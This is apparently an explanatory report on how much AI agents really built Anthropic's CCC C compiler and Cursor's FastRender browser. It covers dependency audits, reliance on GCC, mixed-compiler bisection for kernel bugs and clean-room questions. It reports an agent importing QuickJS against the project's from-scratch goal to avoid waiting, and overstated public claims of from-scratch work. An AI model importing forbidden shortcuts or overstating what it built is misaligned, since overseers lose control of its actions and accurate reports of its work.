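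All of these errors may come from only a couple of bugs, because the reviewer found just two patterns. The first pattern involved the kernel's jump table, a list of places where the running kernel can switch pieces of code on or off. The reviewer concluded that CCC had produced faulty notes to the linker about how to fill the gaps that an assembler leaves in this table. The second pattern involved the table of functions that the kernel makes available to modules, which are parts such as drivers that it can load later. The reviewer concluded that CCC had produced faulty entries for this table.

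The reviewer also wrote that the kernel claim "needs a footnote" because CCC can't produce the final file. The test shows this for only one way of building the kernel, and Carlini had used another, with GCC's assembler and linker. The reviewer turned on only one GCC option, for the 16-bit code that starts the kernel on a PC, and also used GCC for the kernel's hand-written assembly files. If the default settings in early February were the ones Anthropic described in April, CCC's own assembler processed everything that came from the 2,844 C files.

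The assembler is therefore the most likely reason for the different results. The linker is less likely, because the kernel's build system normally calls it directly, so replacing the compiler doesn't change which linker is used. The errors probably came from GCC's usual linker, after CCC's assembler had given it bad files. CCC's own linker might not have managed the kernel anyway, because the kernel needs a linker that can follow a long script specifying where to put everything in memory. On 1 March the company Blitzy recorded a change to its own copy of CCC, visible on the page for figitaki's proposal, that made the linker for PC processors follow such scripts. Blitzy classed the missing feature as a major problem.

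The configuration could also have made a difference. Linux has thousands of settings, and the build system tests the compiler's capabilities while they are being chosen. Anyone replacing the compiler should therefore name the new one during configuration as well as during the build, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Building Linux with Clang/LLVM*. The reviewer used the same configuration for both compilers. If it was created with GCC, the build system may have turned on features that CCC handles badly. But naming CCC might not have helped much, because it silently ignores many options it doesn't recognise and could therefore pass tests for options it doesn't support. A smaller configuration without modules or the jump table might have avoided both kinds of error.

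CCC versions are harder to compare. The reviewer downloaded the newest code without recording a commit, and Carlini had planned to let Claude keep working on the compiler. By 22 April the repository had 3,982 commits but no releases (versions labelled for other people to use), so later testers can't easily get the version that either the reviewer or Carlini used.

Anthropic's April description of CCC is also consistent with a faulty assembler. Anthropic says that CCC can build the Linux kernel, but the kernel isn't on its separate list of programs that pass their tests with CCC's own assembler and linker. Carlini's claim and the reviewer's result can therefore both be correct if CCC can build a bootable kernel with GCC's assembler but not with its own.

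Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have published a successful boot of a kernel built with CCC, on a PC or on the two other processor families Carlini named. An outsider could test the explanation by repeating the reviewer's build with CCC's options for GCC's assembler and linker turned on. Compiling the C files took the reviewer about 43 minutes. A kernel that then linked and started in an emulator would confirm Carlini's claim for PCs and place the fault in CCC's assembler. If the same errors came back, the fault would more likely be in the assembly code CCC generates, and Carlini's result would depend on a configuration or version the reviewer didn't use.

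## Which existing libraries the browser used

Truell listed HTML parsing, the CSS cascade, layout, text shaping, painting and a JavaScript engine as parts built from scratch. Within days of the announcement, critics started comparing this list with the libraries in FastRender's repository. Many looked at only one file and concluded that the browser was "just servo", but that file wasn't enough to support the conclusion.

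### How to trace a program's dependencies

In a Rust project, the place to start is the manifest, the file named Cargo.toml. This invented example lists three libraries that FastRender also used:

```toml
[dependencies]
html5ever = "0.27"
taffy = { path = "vendor/taffy" }
rquickjs = { version = "0.6", optional = true }
```

The first entry makes Cargo download html5ever, an HTML parser, from the public collection of Rust libraries. The second gives a folder in the project's own repository, so someone has copied the code of Taffy, a layout library, into the project. The last is for rquickjs, which connects Rust programs to the QuickJS JavaScript engine. It is optional, so Cargo leaves it out unless someone turns on a feature that needs it.

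A manifest lists only the libraries that a project requests directly. Those libraries usually need others, and Cargo records the whole set, with exact versions, in a lock file called Cargo.lock. The lock file helps find indirect dependencies, but its length is a poor measure of how much outside code a project uses. One small library can bring in dozens of others, and the file also includes optional libraries that nobody turned on. The command `cargo tree -i html5ever` is more precise because it shows which parts of the project depend on html5ever. The manifest and lock file can also fall out of sync. On a screen that Lin shared with Willison in January, one agent's task was to fix "workspace lockfile drift".

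The lock file gives no download address for a vendored library, so someone has to open the folder and compare the code with the published version. FastRender's JavaScript component, ecma-rs, was harder to trace. It had a place in the `vendor` folder, but the build instructions in wilsonzlin's README treated it as a Git submodule, a link to one commit of another repository. People had to download it separately, and anyone who counted lines without doing so would have missed it.

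The manifest may omit libraries that aren't written in Rust, because a Rust package can contain or fetch them. Build requirements can reveal some of these libraries. FastRender's README didn't list the libraries it used, but its instructions included installing tools for building libaom and libvpx, which handle image and video formats.

Cargo accepts manifest entries for libraries that no code calls, so an entry doesn't prove that the program uses the library. Searching the source code for the library's name usually shows whether it does. In a discussion copied on frontpage, a critic joked that Cursor had written three million lines just to call `servo.render()`. Another programmer replied that this call didn't seem to exist in the code. The critic later narrowed the claim to Servo's CSS and HTML parsers and linked to searches of the repository for both.

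The most informative test is to replace a library with empty functions, so that the program still compiles, and see what stops working. None of the programmers in these discussions reported doing this with FastRender, but the effect on the three-line example page at the start of this account is fairly easy to predict. Without html5ever the page would be blank, because there would be no tree of elements to display. Without cssparser, Servo's CSS parser, the text would lose its colour and probably its bold lettering. The page would look the same without Taffy, which arranges only more complicated layouts, or without QuickJS, because JavaScript was off.

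### The libraries by function

Programmers compiled a list of FastRender's libraries under a comment by nindalf on the forum Hacker News. Lin discussed several of the libraries with Willison. The last column of the table covers the version people could run in January and is partly inferred from what the browser displayed.

| Function | Library | Who wrote it | Core engine work? | Active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
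| HTML parsing | html5ever | Servo developers | Yes | Yes |
| CSS parsing | cssparser | Servo developers | Yes | Yes |
| Matching CSS rules to elements | selectors | Servo developers | Yes | Yes |
| Flexbox and grid layout | Taffy (vendored) | Taffy developers, with changes by agents | Yes | Yes |
| JavaScript | ecma-rs | Lin, then agents | Yes | No |
| JavaScript | QuickJS, through rquickjs | Fabrice Bellard, Charlie Gordon and others | Yes | No |
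| Text shaping | HarfBuzz | HarfBuzz developers | Yes, but Chrome and Firefox use it too | Yes |
| Drawing shapes as pixels | tiny-skia | Open-source Rust developers | Partly | Probably |
| SVG images | resvg | Open-source Rust developers | Partly | Probably, on pages with such images |
| Windows, controls and access to the graphics card | winit, egui, wgpu | Open-source Rust developers | No | Yes |
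| Image and video formats | libaom, libvpx | Alliance for Open Media, Google | No | Unclear |
| WebSocket connections | tungstenite | Open-source Rust developers | No | Probably not, since scripts open them |

A browser can use an existing HTML parser and still have its own DOM. html5ever reads the tags and applies the HTML standard's rules for faulty ones, then calls the browser's own code to create each element. The agents could therefore have written the DOM, as Lin said they did, even though the browser used html5ever.

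CSS work is divided similarly. Servo's *Layout Overview*, a guide for the engine's developers, explains that cssparser only splits a style sheet into rules and their parts, while a separate component calculates the final style of each element. FastRender also used the selectors library, which determines whether a rule applies to a particular element. If one rule makes paragraphs red and another makes one of those paragraphs green, the selectors library can establish that both apply to that paragraph. Choosing between them requires the cascade, which no library on the published lists implements.

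Taffy does layout work that Truell had claimed for the engine. nicoburns, who maintains Taffy, confirmed in nindalf's discussion that FastRender used it for flexbox and grid. Flexbox arranges items in a row or column where they can grow and shrink, grid arranges them in rows and columns at once, and modern websites use both heavily. Willison, commenting as simonw, found a vendored copy of Taffy with a note explaining some minor changes. He called Taffy "the most robust ammunition" for anyone who wanted to deny that the engine was from scratch, though he didn't think it detracted much from what the agents had achieved.

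The JavaScript engine is the most confusing part because FastRender had two. A programmer who skimmed the code found QuickJS, an engine called vm-js inside ecma-rs, and some logic for choosing between them. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, described ecma-rs as a copy of his personal JavaScript parser project but also said that the virtual machine was being developed as part of the browser. Both statements can be true, because a parser only works out the structure of a script and a virtual machine executes it. The agents could have built the virtual machine on top of Lin's parser, though one critic thought the two statements contradicted each other. Even so, part of the engine began as Lin's own work before the agents were involved. The history of ecma-rs could show how large that part was.

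Several of the libraries were also outdated. nicoburns pointed out that FastRender used version 0.17 of wgpu, from June 2023, although version 28 had come out in December 2025. Another commenter had often seen agents type an entry into a manifest instead of running `cargo add`, which looks up the current version. The agent then has to recall a version number from its training. This plausibly explains the old versions, and it suggests that nobody had reviewed the list of libraries before the announcement.

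### The "just Servo" charge

nindalf quoted Truell's post, picked out html5ever, cssparser and rquickjs from the manifest, and concluded that the browser was "just servo" with "extra steps". The charge spread quickly. pavlov called the result "nothing more than a non-functional wrapper for Servo" and wanted a comment making that point at the top of the main discussion about the browser. On frontpage, one commenter who had been defending Cursor withdrew the defence after reading that Servo was a dependency.

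There is a reasonable case for the charge. FastRender used code by Servo's developers to read HTML and CSS and match CSS rules to elements, and it couldn't have displayed a normal page without that code. Servo uses Taffy, a separate library, for grid layout, but has its own code for flexbox. Taffy began as a derivative of Yoga, the flexbox code from React Native, a toolkit for mobile apps.

But nindalf's evidence was weaker than it looked. Servo uses Mozilla's SpiderMonkey as its JavaScript engine, so rquickjs is a difference between Cursor's browser and Servo. The other two libraries, html5ever and cssparser, do a small part of what Servo does. One programmer replied to pavlov that Servo's main repository contains over 300,000 lines of Rust, excluding tests, and that neither library is in it.

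FastRender probably depended on Servo less than Blitz, another browser engine, does. nicoburns, who also works on Blitz, wrote that the main thing it takes from Servo is Stylo, a complete CSS engine that Firefox also uses. He described html5ever as a "smaller thing". Thanks to Stylo, he had recently added support for CSS transitions and animations to Blitz in about two days. None of the published lists of FastRender's libraries includes Stylo.

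Willison answered the charge on frontpage by linking to the manifest and writing that Servo wasn't a dependency. Another commenter pointed out cssparser and html5ever. Willison agreed and added Taffy to the list, but he still objected to the word "wrapper" because it implied that FastRender had no rendering code of its own. He was right, because a wrapper for Servo would display pages about as well as Servo does, and nicoburns noted that both Servo and Blitz laid out Google's homepage better than FastRender did in a screenshot. This comparison is better evidence than the glitches Willison had mentioned in his comments on Lin's post.

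Replying to critics as wilsonzlin, Lin listed the parts "being developed" by the agents, including the DOM, the CSS cascade, block, inline and table layout, painting, text handling, the JavaScript virtual machine and the browser's controls. Block layout stacks elements such as paragraphs, and inline layout places words within lines. Lin had an obvious interest in the outcome, and "being developed" doesn't show how complete each part was.

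Some of the outside support for Lin's list is unreliable. A programmer called M4v3R complained that critics had read the manifest without checking whether the browser used the libraries in it, a fair criticism of nindalf. But he wrote in one comment that the selectors library was about all FastRender borrowed from Servo, and in another that it also used Servo for HTML and some low-level structures. He also called the JavaScript engine "functioning", although the version people could try didn't run scripts.

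nicoburns is a better witness because he develops layout code. He wrote that the older layout modes, such as block and inline, "seem to be custom code". They looked to him similar to Servo's but not the same, which raises the separate question of whether the agents reproduced code from training. He added that he hadn't compared them closely.

Gregory Terzian, one of Servo's maintainers, agreed in a reply to Lin that FastRender wasn't just wired-up dependencies, and added that it wasn't copied from existing engines either. He meant this as an insult, since he thought the design was too bad to have come from anywhere else. His judgement is fairly convincing because he was trying to show that the project had failed, and he would have been well placed to recognise Servo's code.

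An automated analysis, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), is also consistent with Lin's list. Its map of the code shows JavaScript, layout and style among the largest components. The map doesn't show who wrote these components or whether the browser used them, but a thin wrapper wouldn't need large components for layout and style.

The charge as nindalf and pavlov worded it is therefore false. FastRender borrowed the parts of Servo that read and match HTML and CSS, but had its own code for much of what happens afterwards. Critics could have made a stronger case by comparing the libraries with Truell's list item by item.

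### Which of Truell's claims survive

Truell's claim that HTML parsing and text shaping were from scratch is wrong, because the browser used html5ever for parsing and HarfBuzz for shaping. Lin called the agents' work a "text pipeline", which could include choosing fonts and breaking lines, and the agents may have written a lot of code for those tasks. But Truell specifically named shaping. Using HarfBuzz was sensible, since browsers normally import a shaping library and Servo's own manifest lists HarfBuzz.

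The layout claim is partly true. The agents seem to have written the layout modes for ordinary text and tables, while Taffy handled flexbox and grid, which websites typically use for menus, toolbars and overall page structure. A plainly formatted article might hardly need Taffy. Truell said that the browser worked best on simple websites, but he listed layout among the engine's parts without that qualification.

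Truell's claim about the CSS cascade holds up. He never said the agents wrote the CSS parser, so the browser's use of cssparser doesn't contradict him, although the cascade relied on the selectors library to find the matching rules. His claim about painting mostly holds up too. Lin said agents wrote the painting systems, which decide what to draw and in what order, and libraries such as tiny-skia turned the result into pixels. Chrome also uses a library, Skia, for that last step.

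Truell's "custom JS VM", ecma-rs, was custom in that it wasn't a ready-made engine. Lin told nindalf that the virtual machine was "custom and not QuickJS". But the code started from Lin's parser, so the description "from scratch" is doubtful, and the repository also contained QuickJS.

The evidence against the false claims is stronger than the evidence for the true ones. Anyone can find html5ever in a few minutes by checking the manifest and searching the code. Confirming that the agents wrote the CSS cascade would require reading a large amount of code and comparing it with other engines. The evidence for the true claims consists of Lin's word, the opinions of a few programmers and the absence of a library that could have done the work.

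### Why the agents added libraries

The agents chose almost all the libraries themselves. They knew the browser was supposed to be built from scratch, but their instructions set no rule on libraries. In February, Lin called the omission an oversight.

The project began using Taffy, a library for flexbox and grid layout, very early, before it had become a full browser. At that stage Lin planned to display pages without JavaScript, and Taffy was a quick way to get more of them to look right. Later agents inherited the vendored copy and changed it as they worked, so it gradually became a mixture of the library's original code and their own.

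An agent added QuickJS because it needed to run JavaScript for its own task and knew that other agents were still writing the browser's JavaScript engine. Lin recalled the agent explaining that it wanted to avoid waiting, and suggesting that QuickJS be removed once the proper engine was ready. Willison compared this to an engineer on a large team who gets tired of waiting for another team and installs a library.

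The comparison is a good one, but Lin's harness probably made such shortcuts more likely. Each worker agent was responsible only for its own task and couldn't talk to the other workers. An engineer in a company can ask a colleague when the JavaScript engine will be ready, and a manager can object to adding a second engine. A worker in Lin's system could mention the library in its report to its planner, but the planner had no rule against libraries. For an agent with one narrow task, importing working code is usually the best choice, even if it undermines a goal of the whole project.

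Lin wrote that agents had used some libraries as "temporary scaffolding" until their own versions were ready. These libraries were still in the public code when the browser was announced, and readers couldn't tell from the manifest which entries the agents meant to keep. Temporary libraries tend to stay because the program works well with them and someone has to create a task to remove them.

### The later run with forbidden libraries

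After the criticism, Lin said he had begun removing many of the libraries and having replacements developed alongside the browser. He told Willison that a new experiment was getting rid of Taffy completely. In February he reported that the instructions for a later run set out a dependency policy and listed the libraries agents must not use, "which corrected this".

The method is plausible because Lin had found that agents generally respond better to firm limits than to reminders. For example, "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than asking agents to remember to finish their work. A list of forbidden libraries is a firm limit, and a harness could enforce it by rejecting any commit that adds a listed library to the lock file. Lin didn't say whether his harness did this.

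However, Lin's statement is almost the only evidence of the result. His post doesn't include the list or identify a version of the code, and nobody outside Cursor appears to have published a check. The screen he shared with Willison on 22 January showed a run that had lasted nearly 46 hours, with 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished. Some tasks concerned parsing style sheets and the correctness of a selector engine. This is slight evidence that the agents were writing their own replacements for cssparser and selectors, but they could also have been improving code that still called those libraries. Lin didn't say that this was the run with the list.

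One programmer in pavlov's discussion watched agents work in a newer FastRender repository and counted about 1.5 million lines, excluding vendored libraries, but didn't report which libraries remained. Software Improvement Group had looked at FastRender's use of open-source libraries by 19 February but left its findings for a possible follow-up.

With the list and a commit number, an outsider could quickly test Lin's statement by searching the lock file for each forbidden name. This search would miss library source that an agent had copied into an ordinary folder under a new name, or a close imitation written from memory. For a full check, the outsider would also need to compare the new code with the forbidden libraries. They would also need to open the same pages in both versions, because agents could satisfy the ban by dropping a feature that a library used to provide.

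## How the compiler depended on GCC

CCC's manifest doesn't list its connections to GCC. GCC did some jobs when CCC compiled certain programs, and others only while the agents were writing CCC. Only its help with compiling could contradict Anthropic's statements about what the finished compiler needs, but its help during development affects how much credit the agents deserve.

| What GCC supplied | When CCC or the agents needed it | Claim it affects |
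|---|---|---|
| 16-bit start-up code | Building Linux for PCs | CCC can build a bootable PC kernel |
| Assembler and linker | The February demonstration; optional by April | CCC has no dependencies |
| Two header files | Compiling almost any C program | CCC needs no external toolchain |
| "Torture" tests | Development | The agents' share of the credit |
| Correctly compiled parts of the kernel | Development | The agents' share of the credit |

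### Start-up code for PCs

A PC processor traditionally starts in a 16-bit mode called real mode. Linux includes a small program that runs in this mode, gathers information about the machine and switches the processor to a more modern mode. The program must fit in 32 KB. Carlini reported that CCC could compile it correctly but produced more than 60 KB of code, so CCC called GCC for this step.

CCC had no code generator for 16-bit mode. It used 32-bit instructions and added prefix bytes, which tell the processor to treat an instruction's data or addresses as 32-bit. The prefixes take up space, but GCC's own 16-bit option uses them too, and its output fits within the limit. The main problem was probably that CCC generates bulky code in general. In harshanu.space's test, CCC's version of SQLite was nearly three times as large as GCC's. At that ratio, GCC would produce roughly 20 KB where CCC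 produced 60 KB, so a better optimiser might have been enough to meet the limit.

This dependence affects only the claim about PCs. According to Carlini, CCC compiled the kernel for ARM and RISC-V processors without GCC's help, and ordinary programs never run in real mode. He also wrote that Claude "simply cheats" at this step, which is too harsh for a fallback he had openly described. Still, a PC kernel needs this code to boot in the traditional way, so CCC could build one only with help from GCC or another compiler that produces compact 16-bit code, such as Clang.

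In April, Anthropic's README still described GCC as an optional fallback for the 16-bit code, and the default build didn't include that fallback. Unless Claude had made CCC's output much smaller by then, 16-bit code compiled with the default build would still have exceeded the 32 KB limit. The README didn't list this problem among the compiler's known limitations.

### Whether CCC's assembler and linker replaced GCC's

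The "GCC assembler and linker" in Carlini's demonstration come from binutils, a separate GNU package that GCC uses. A commenter called logicprog therefore dismissed complaints about them, arguing that Anthropic had set out to write only a compiler. That defence is reasonable if "compiler" means only the stage that produces assembly language. But Anthropic's README lists an assembler and a linker among the parts Claude wrote, so the README should be judged on those parts too.

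CCC's own tools seem to have taken over for ordinary programs, perhaps within days of the release. The reviewer at harshanu.space had tested CCC by 8 February with GCC turned on only for 16-bit code. The SQLite program CCC built contained no internal function names, while GCC's version contained more than 1,500. The GNU linker normally keeps such names, so CCC's own linker probably made the file. The program also gave correct answers, which would be unlikely if the assembler or linker had made serious mistakes.

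Four days later, *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* repeated the criticism that CCC still used GCC's assembler and linker. But its author had built CCC without either option, so the successful tests probably used CCC's own tools. The command `ccc --version` prints "Backend: standalone" when CCC uses its own assembler and linker.

By April, Anthropic had named 16 programs that passed their tests with these tools, including Redis, the Lua language and the game Doom. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but its results are consistent with the outside ones from February. harshanu.space's kernel build, however, failed, most likely because of CCC's assembler. A complete build would also need an assembler that accepts the kernel's hand-written assembly files.

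### Headers and support libraries

CCC needs GCC's copies of stddef.h and stdarg.h, which is why Hello World failed. This affects more programs than its reliance on GCC for 16-bit code. In *Missing GCC include*, a discussion on the LLVM project's forum, a Clang user asked to add GCC's header folder to Clang's search list and was told that Clang shouldn't use GCC's copies.

CCC can use GCC's header files because it recognises the names GCC's developers invented for internal features. For instance, GCC's stdarg.h defines the standard operation `va_start` in terms of `__builtin_va_start`, which the compiler itself has to supply. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* tested functions that take a varying number of arguments and found that CCC handled `va_start` correctly once it had found stdarg.h.

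LCCC is a later, modified copy of CCC. Its *Getting Started* guide describes the assembler and linker as completely standalone, with no need for GCC's, but still requires users to install GCC for the two headers.

Anthropic's README mentions two smaller connections to GCC. It tells users who compile programs for another type of processor to install that processor's system files, and gives a GCC compiler for ARM as an example. On ARM and RISC-V, CCC also relies on helper functions from GCC's support library, libgcc, or from LLVM's equivalent, to handle a high-precision number type called `long double`. This is normal, since Clang often uses libgcc on Linux too, but it is hard to reconcile with the README's phrase "Zero compiler-specific dependencies".

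### Why the agents got stuck on the kernel

The agents used GCC's torture tests to guide their work, but the tests did not become part of CCC. Most are small programs, and GCC's developers added many of them after an earlier version of GCC had compiled something wrongly, so they gave the agents a record of past compiler mistakes. A typical test checks its own result, so an agent can run it without running GCC. The tests also made it easy to divide the work, because each agent could pick a different failing test.

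Once CCC passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different small program to compile. But compiling the kernel was a single task, and Carlini's 16 agents got stuck on it. A kernel with several faults usually stops at the first one it reaches, so every agent saw the same failure. The 16 agents accomplished little more than one would have, because each fixed the same bug and overwrote the others' changes.

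Carlini's solution was to mix files from the two compilers. The kernel consists of thousands of C files that are compiled separately and then linked. CCC and GCC are supposed to follow the same rules for placing data in memory and passing values between functions, so a linker can combine their files. The method worked like this:

1. The harness chose a random minority of the files for CCC and had GCC compile the rest.
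2. It combined the results and tested the kernel.
3. If the kernel worked, the problem wasn't in CCC's share of the files.
4. If the kernel failed, the harness recompiled some of CCC's files with GCC and tested again, which narrowed down where the fault was.
5. An agent then fixed the bug behind the failure, while other agents worked on bugs in other files.

The agents could assume that the parts of the kernel compiled by GCC were correct, so the kernel's behaviour showed them whether the parts compiled by CCC were correct too. Carlini called GCC an oracle, but this method did not require comparing the two compilers' output for a file.

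### A worked example

Suppose CCC compiles one kernel file wrongly out of 2,844, the number in harshanu.space's test. The harness can give half the files to CCC and the rest to GCC. The kernel fails only if the faulty file is in CCC's half, so the test halves the number of files that could be at fault. Repeating this finds the file in at most 12 tests, because 2¹² is 4,096. Checking one file at a time could take thousands.

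A harness can shorten each step by compiling every file once with each compiler and keeping both versions. Each step then requires only linking and booting, although the agents have to recompile CCC's versions after changing the compiler. Rebuilding the whole kernel at each step would be slower. A full build with GCC took harshanu.space's reviewer 73 minutes, so 12 full builds would take more than 14 hours.

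Now suppose 20 files are faulty, and each is bad enough to stop the kernel by itself. If CCC compiles everything, every agent starts with all 20 faults. If the harness instead gives each file to CCC with probability 1/20, CCC gets about 142 files on average. The probability that exactly one of them is faulty is

20 × (1/20) × (19/20)¹⁹ ≈ 0.377, or about 38%.

The 20 counts the ways to choose the one faulty file, 1/20 is the chance that CCC gets it, and the last factor is the chance that GCC gets the other 19. Larger and smaller shares work less well:

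| Chance that CCC gets a file | Average number of files | No faulty file | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 | 569 | 1% | 6% | 93% |
| 1/20 | 142 | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 1/100 | 28 | 82% | 17% | 2% |

With 16 agents and a chance of 1/20, about six agents would have a kernel with a single faulty file. Because the choices are random, those six would have about five different faulty files between them on average. Each could find its faulty file by halving its set of 142 files about eight times. Another six or so would have a working kernel and could make a new random selection.

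The remaining four would have several faulty files. They could still find one by repeatedly halving the selection, because at least one half must fail if each fault is enough to stop the kernel. But they couldn't confirm the fix by booting the original selection, since another fault would still stop it. An agent with only one faulty file could confirm its fix this way, and all the symptoms it sees would come from that file.

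The agents wouldn't know in advance how many files were faulty, but they could adjust CCC's share based on how often the kernel worked. If almost every selection failed, they could give CCC fewer files, then more as they fixed bugs. Carlini didn't publish the shares he used, but he reported that CCC could eventually compile all the files.

The example is somewhat too favourable because a single compiler bug can break many files. The thousands of linking errors in harshanu.space's test, for instance, followed only two patterns. Two agents could therefore track down different files and still fix the same bug.

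The search is an old idea. In *Re: binary search debugging of compilers* (2023), an exchange among compiler programmers, Russ Cox connected it with group testing, in which people test many samples together and divide only the groups that test positive. He mentioned a method based on binary search that Hwang published in 1972. Thomas Koenig replied that people routinely use a similar search to find newly introduced errors in GCC.

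### Files that fail only together

After CCC could handle the files separately, Carlini still found pairs that failed when CCC compiled both files but worked when it compiled only one. He gave no example, but suppose file A passes a 32-bit number to file B in a 64-bit register. CCC's version of A leaves old data in the unused half of the register, and CCC's version of B wrongly assumes that half is zero. Compiling either file with GCC prevents the failure, because GCC's version of A sets the unused half to zero and GCC's version of B ignores it.

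Random selections rarely expose such a pair when CCC compiles few of the files. If CCC compiles each file with probability 1/20, it compiles both files in a pair about once in 400 selections. At a probability of 1/2, it compiles both a quarter of the time, and when it compiles the whole kernel, it always compiles both. This would explain why the pairs became a problem late in the work.

Simple halving also breaks down, because about half of all random divisions put A and B on different sides. Both sides then work, although the two together fail. Delta debugging deals with this by also testing what happens when it removes small groups from the failing set. Suppose CCC compiles files 1 to 8, and the kernel fails only if CCC compiles both 2 and 7:

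1. Files 1 to 4 work, and so do files 5 to 8, so neither half can be discarded.
2. The harness divides the files into pairs, and each pair works when CCC compiles only that pair.
3. It then gives one pair at a time back to GCC. Without 3 and 4 the kernel still fails, so those two files don't matter. The same is true of 5 and 6.
4. That leaves 1, 2, 7 and 8. The harness removes single files and finds that it can drop 1 and 8.
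5. Removing either 2 or 7 makes the kernel work, so the search stops there.

Removing anything from the resulting set makes the failure disappear. An agent can then study how two files interact, which is much easier than searching the whole kernel.

Mixing compilers can also create failures that neither compiler would cause alone. If CCC arranged shared data differently from GCC, a mixed kernel could fail even though a kernel built entirely with CCC worked. That would still be a bug worth fixing, because CCC is supposed to be compatible with GCC.

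### How much of the achievement was GCC's

One could reasonably object that GCC did part of the agents' work. It could supply a correctly compiled version of any kernel file whenever the agents needed one, and they had got stuck without it. This is more help than the phrase "from scratch" normally suggests.

The usual reply is that compiler developers have long worked this way. In a 1998 paper that used C compilers as its main example, William McKeeman of Digital Equipment Corporation described differential testing, in which a tester gives the same input to several programs and looks for disagreements. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports on three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The testing found more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently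 produced wrong code for others.

John Regehr, one of Csmith's creators, later tested CCC. According to Regehr (2026), Csmith doesn't compute what its programs should print, so it relies on comparing the output of two compilers, or of one compiler at two settings. YARPGen, a second tool from his group, calculates the correct output as it generates each program, so it doesn't need another compiler. An earlier test on GitHub found that CCC miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

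One of Regehr's examples divided 3,357,492,005 by 3 and passed the result through a short function. The program should print 1119164001, but it printed something else when compiled with CCC. He reduced each failure to a few lines and gave it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GCC and LLVM available as references. After Codex had fixed 11 bugs, he found no more miscompilations in about 200,000 further programs from each tool.

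Going by Codex's descriptions, seven of the 11 bugs were in optimisations. A developer could have looked for those without GCC, by comparing CCC's normal output with its output when optimisations were off. That would have required a separate setting that turns off CCC's optimisation passes, because CCC treats the ordinary `-O0` and `-O2` settings identically. The other four bugs were in basic translation, where both outputs would probably have contained the same mistake. For those, the developer needed GCC, YARPGen or some other source of right answers.

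The reply shows that Carlini's method was legitimate, but it doesn't show that GCC's contribution was small. Yang and colleagues were mostly looking for errors in compilers that already worked, whereas Carlini's agents needed GCC to make progress together on the kernel. However, CCC had passed 99% of its tests before Carlini introduced the mixed builds. GCC's help as an oracle, which doesn't require any GCC code in CCC, therefore counts most against the kernel result and much less against CCC's ability to compile ordinary programs.

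The agents could also have used GCC more directly, by running `gcc -S` on a C file and reading the assembly that GCC produces. Carlini didn't say whether they did. This would be a stronger form of dependence than the mixed builds, because it would have shown the agents good assembly for that file, not just whether their own compiler's output worked.

### What the method needs

Comparison testing needs a program that already does the same job correctly. In beardyw's discussion, a commenter called luckystarr reported checking a new MIB compiler against an established program, smidump. MIB compilers process files that describe what network equipment can report. luckystarr said the method worked well but suits only new versions of existing software. Lattner made a similar point about coding agents in general, since nobody has a test suite for an idea that doesn't exist yet.

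The existing program doesn't have to be perfect to still serve as a reference. According to luckystarr, smidump crashes on some inputs that the new program handles. A crash is easy to recognise as a fault in the reference, but if the reference silently gives a wrong answer, an agent may change correct code to match it. A second reference reduces this risk, and Regehr gave Codex two.

Some C programs also have no single correct behavior, because the C standard leaves the results of certain operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. Two correct compilers can then produce programs that behave differently. Regehr once accidentally gave Codex a faulty test of this kind, and it "did go badly wrong". He noticed the problem and threw away the work, but an agent working alone might have kept it.

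Carlini's mixed builds also require parts from the old and new programs to fit together. Compiled C files do, because compilers for the same system follow the same detailed rules for how code connects. Browsers can't easily exchange parts this way. Rašić's agents could compare their page with Chromium's, but they couldn't have replaced a random 5% of Chromium's files with their own and expected the result to run.

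Testing against a reference compiler, even a perfect one, covers only what someone chooses to compare. In *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles*, Regehr (2026) wrote that CCC still had 34 miscompilation bugs after passing GCC's torture tests, and that Carlini would have prevented them by including Csmith and YARPGen in the testing. Regehr knew of no good automatic check for a program's overall design, but speed is easier to measure. He suggested counting the instructions executed by programs compiled with CCC and comparing the total with GCC's when its optimisations are off. He thought Claude would have done much better at optimising with this check, though he called this pure speculation.

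## Whether the agents reproduced code they had seen

A program can contain existing code without listing it as a dependency or calling it. A model may reproduce code it memorised during training, or an agent may copy or adapt code from someone else's source file on its machine. A model may also use general knowledge of how compilers and browsers work, as a trained programmer does, and write new code that resembles older code because both follow the same design. Few programmers object to this use of general knowledge, but the result can look much like copied code.

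### Two meanings of "clean room"

Programmers originally used clean rooms to imitate a product without copying its code. Willison (2026), in *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, gives the example of Compaq, which in 1982 cloned IBM's BIOS, the built-in software that starts a PC. One team studied the BIOS and wrote a specification, and a second team wrote a new BIOS from it. Because the second team had never seen IBM's code, it couldn't have copied it, which made the new BIOS easier to defend in court.

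In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a US appeals court found that a program rewritten in this way didn't infringe copyright. The court compared the two programs only after setting aside anything that efficiency or outside constraints had dictated, according to *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026).

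Carlini used "clean room" to mean only that the agents were offline. This stopped them from looking up GCC's code, but it didn't change what the model had already learned. Critics objected that a model trained on public compilers is like a programmer who has spent years reading them, and Compaq would have kept such a programmer off its second team. Defenders replied, correctly, that a model can't store everything it has read. The critics were still right about the term, because the original rule excludes anyone who has read the code, on the grounds that nobody can check how much they remember.

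One could still argue that the term doesn't matter if the code is original. Dan Blanchard made this argument in March 2026, after using Claude to rewrite chardet, a Python library that detects how a text file encodes its characters. He had maintained the old version for over a decade and admitted that the rewrite involved no separation of teams. But he called the clean-room method "a means to an end, not the end itself" and said people should compare the old and new code instead.

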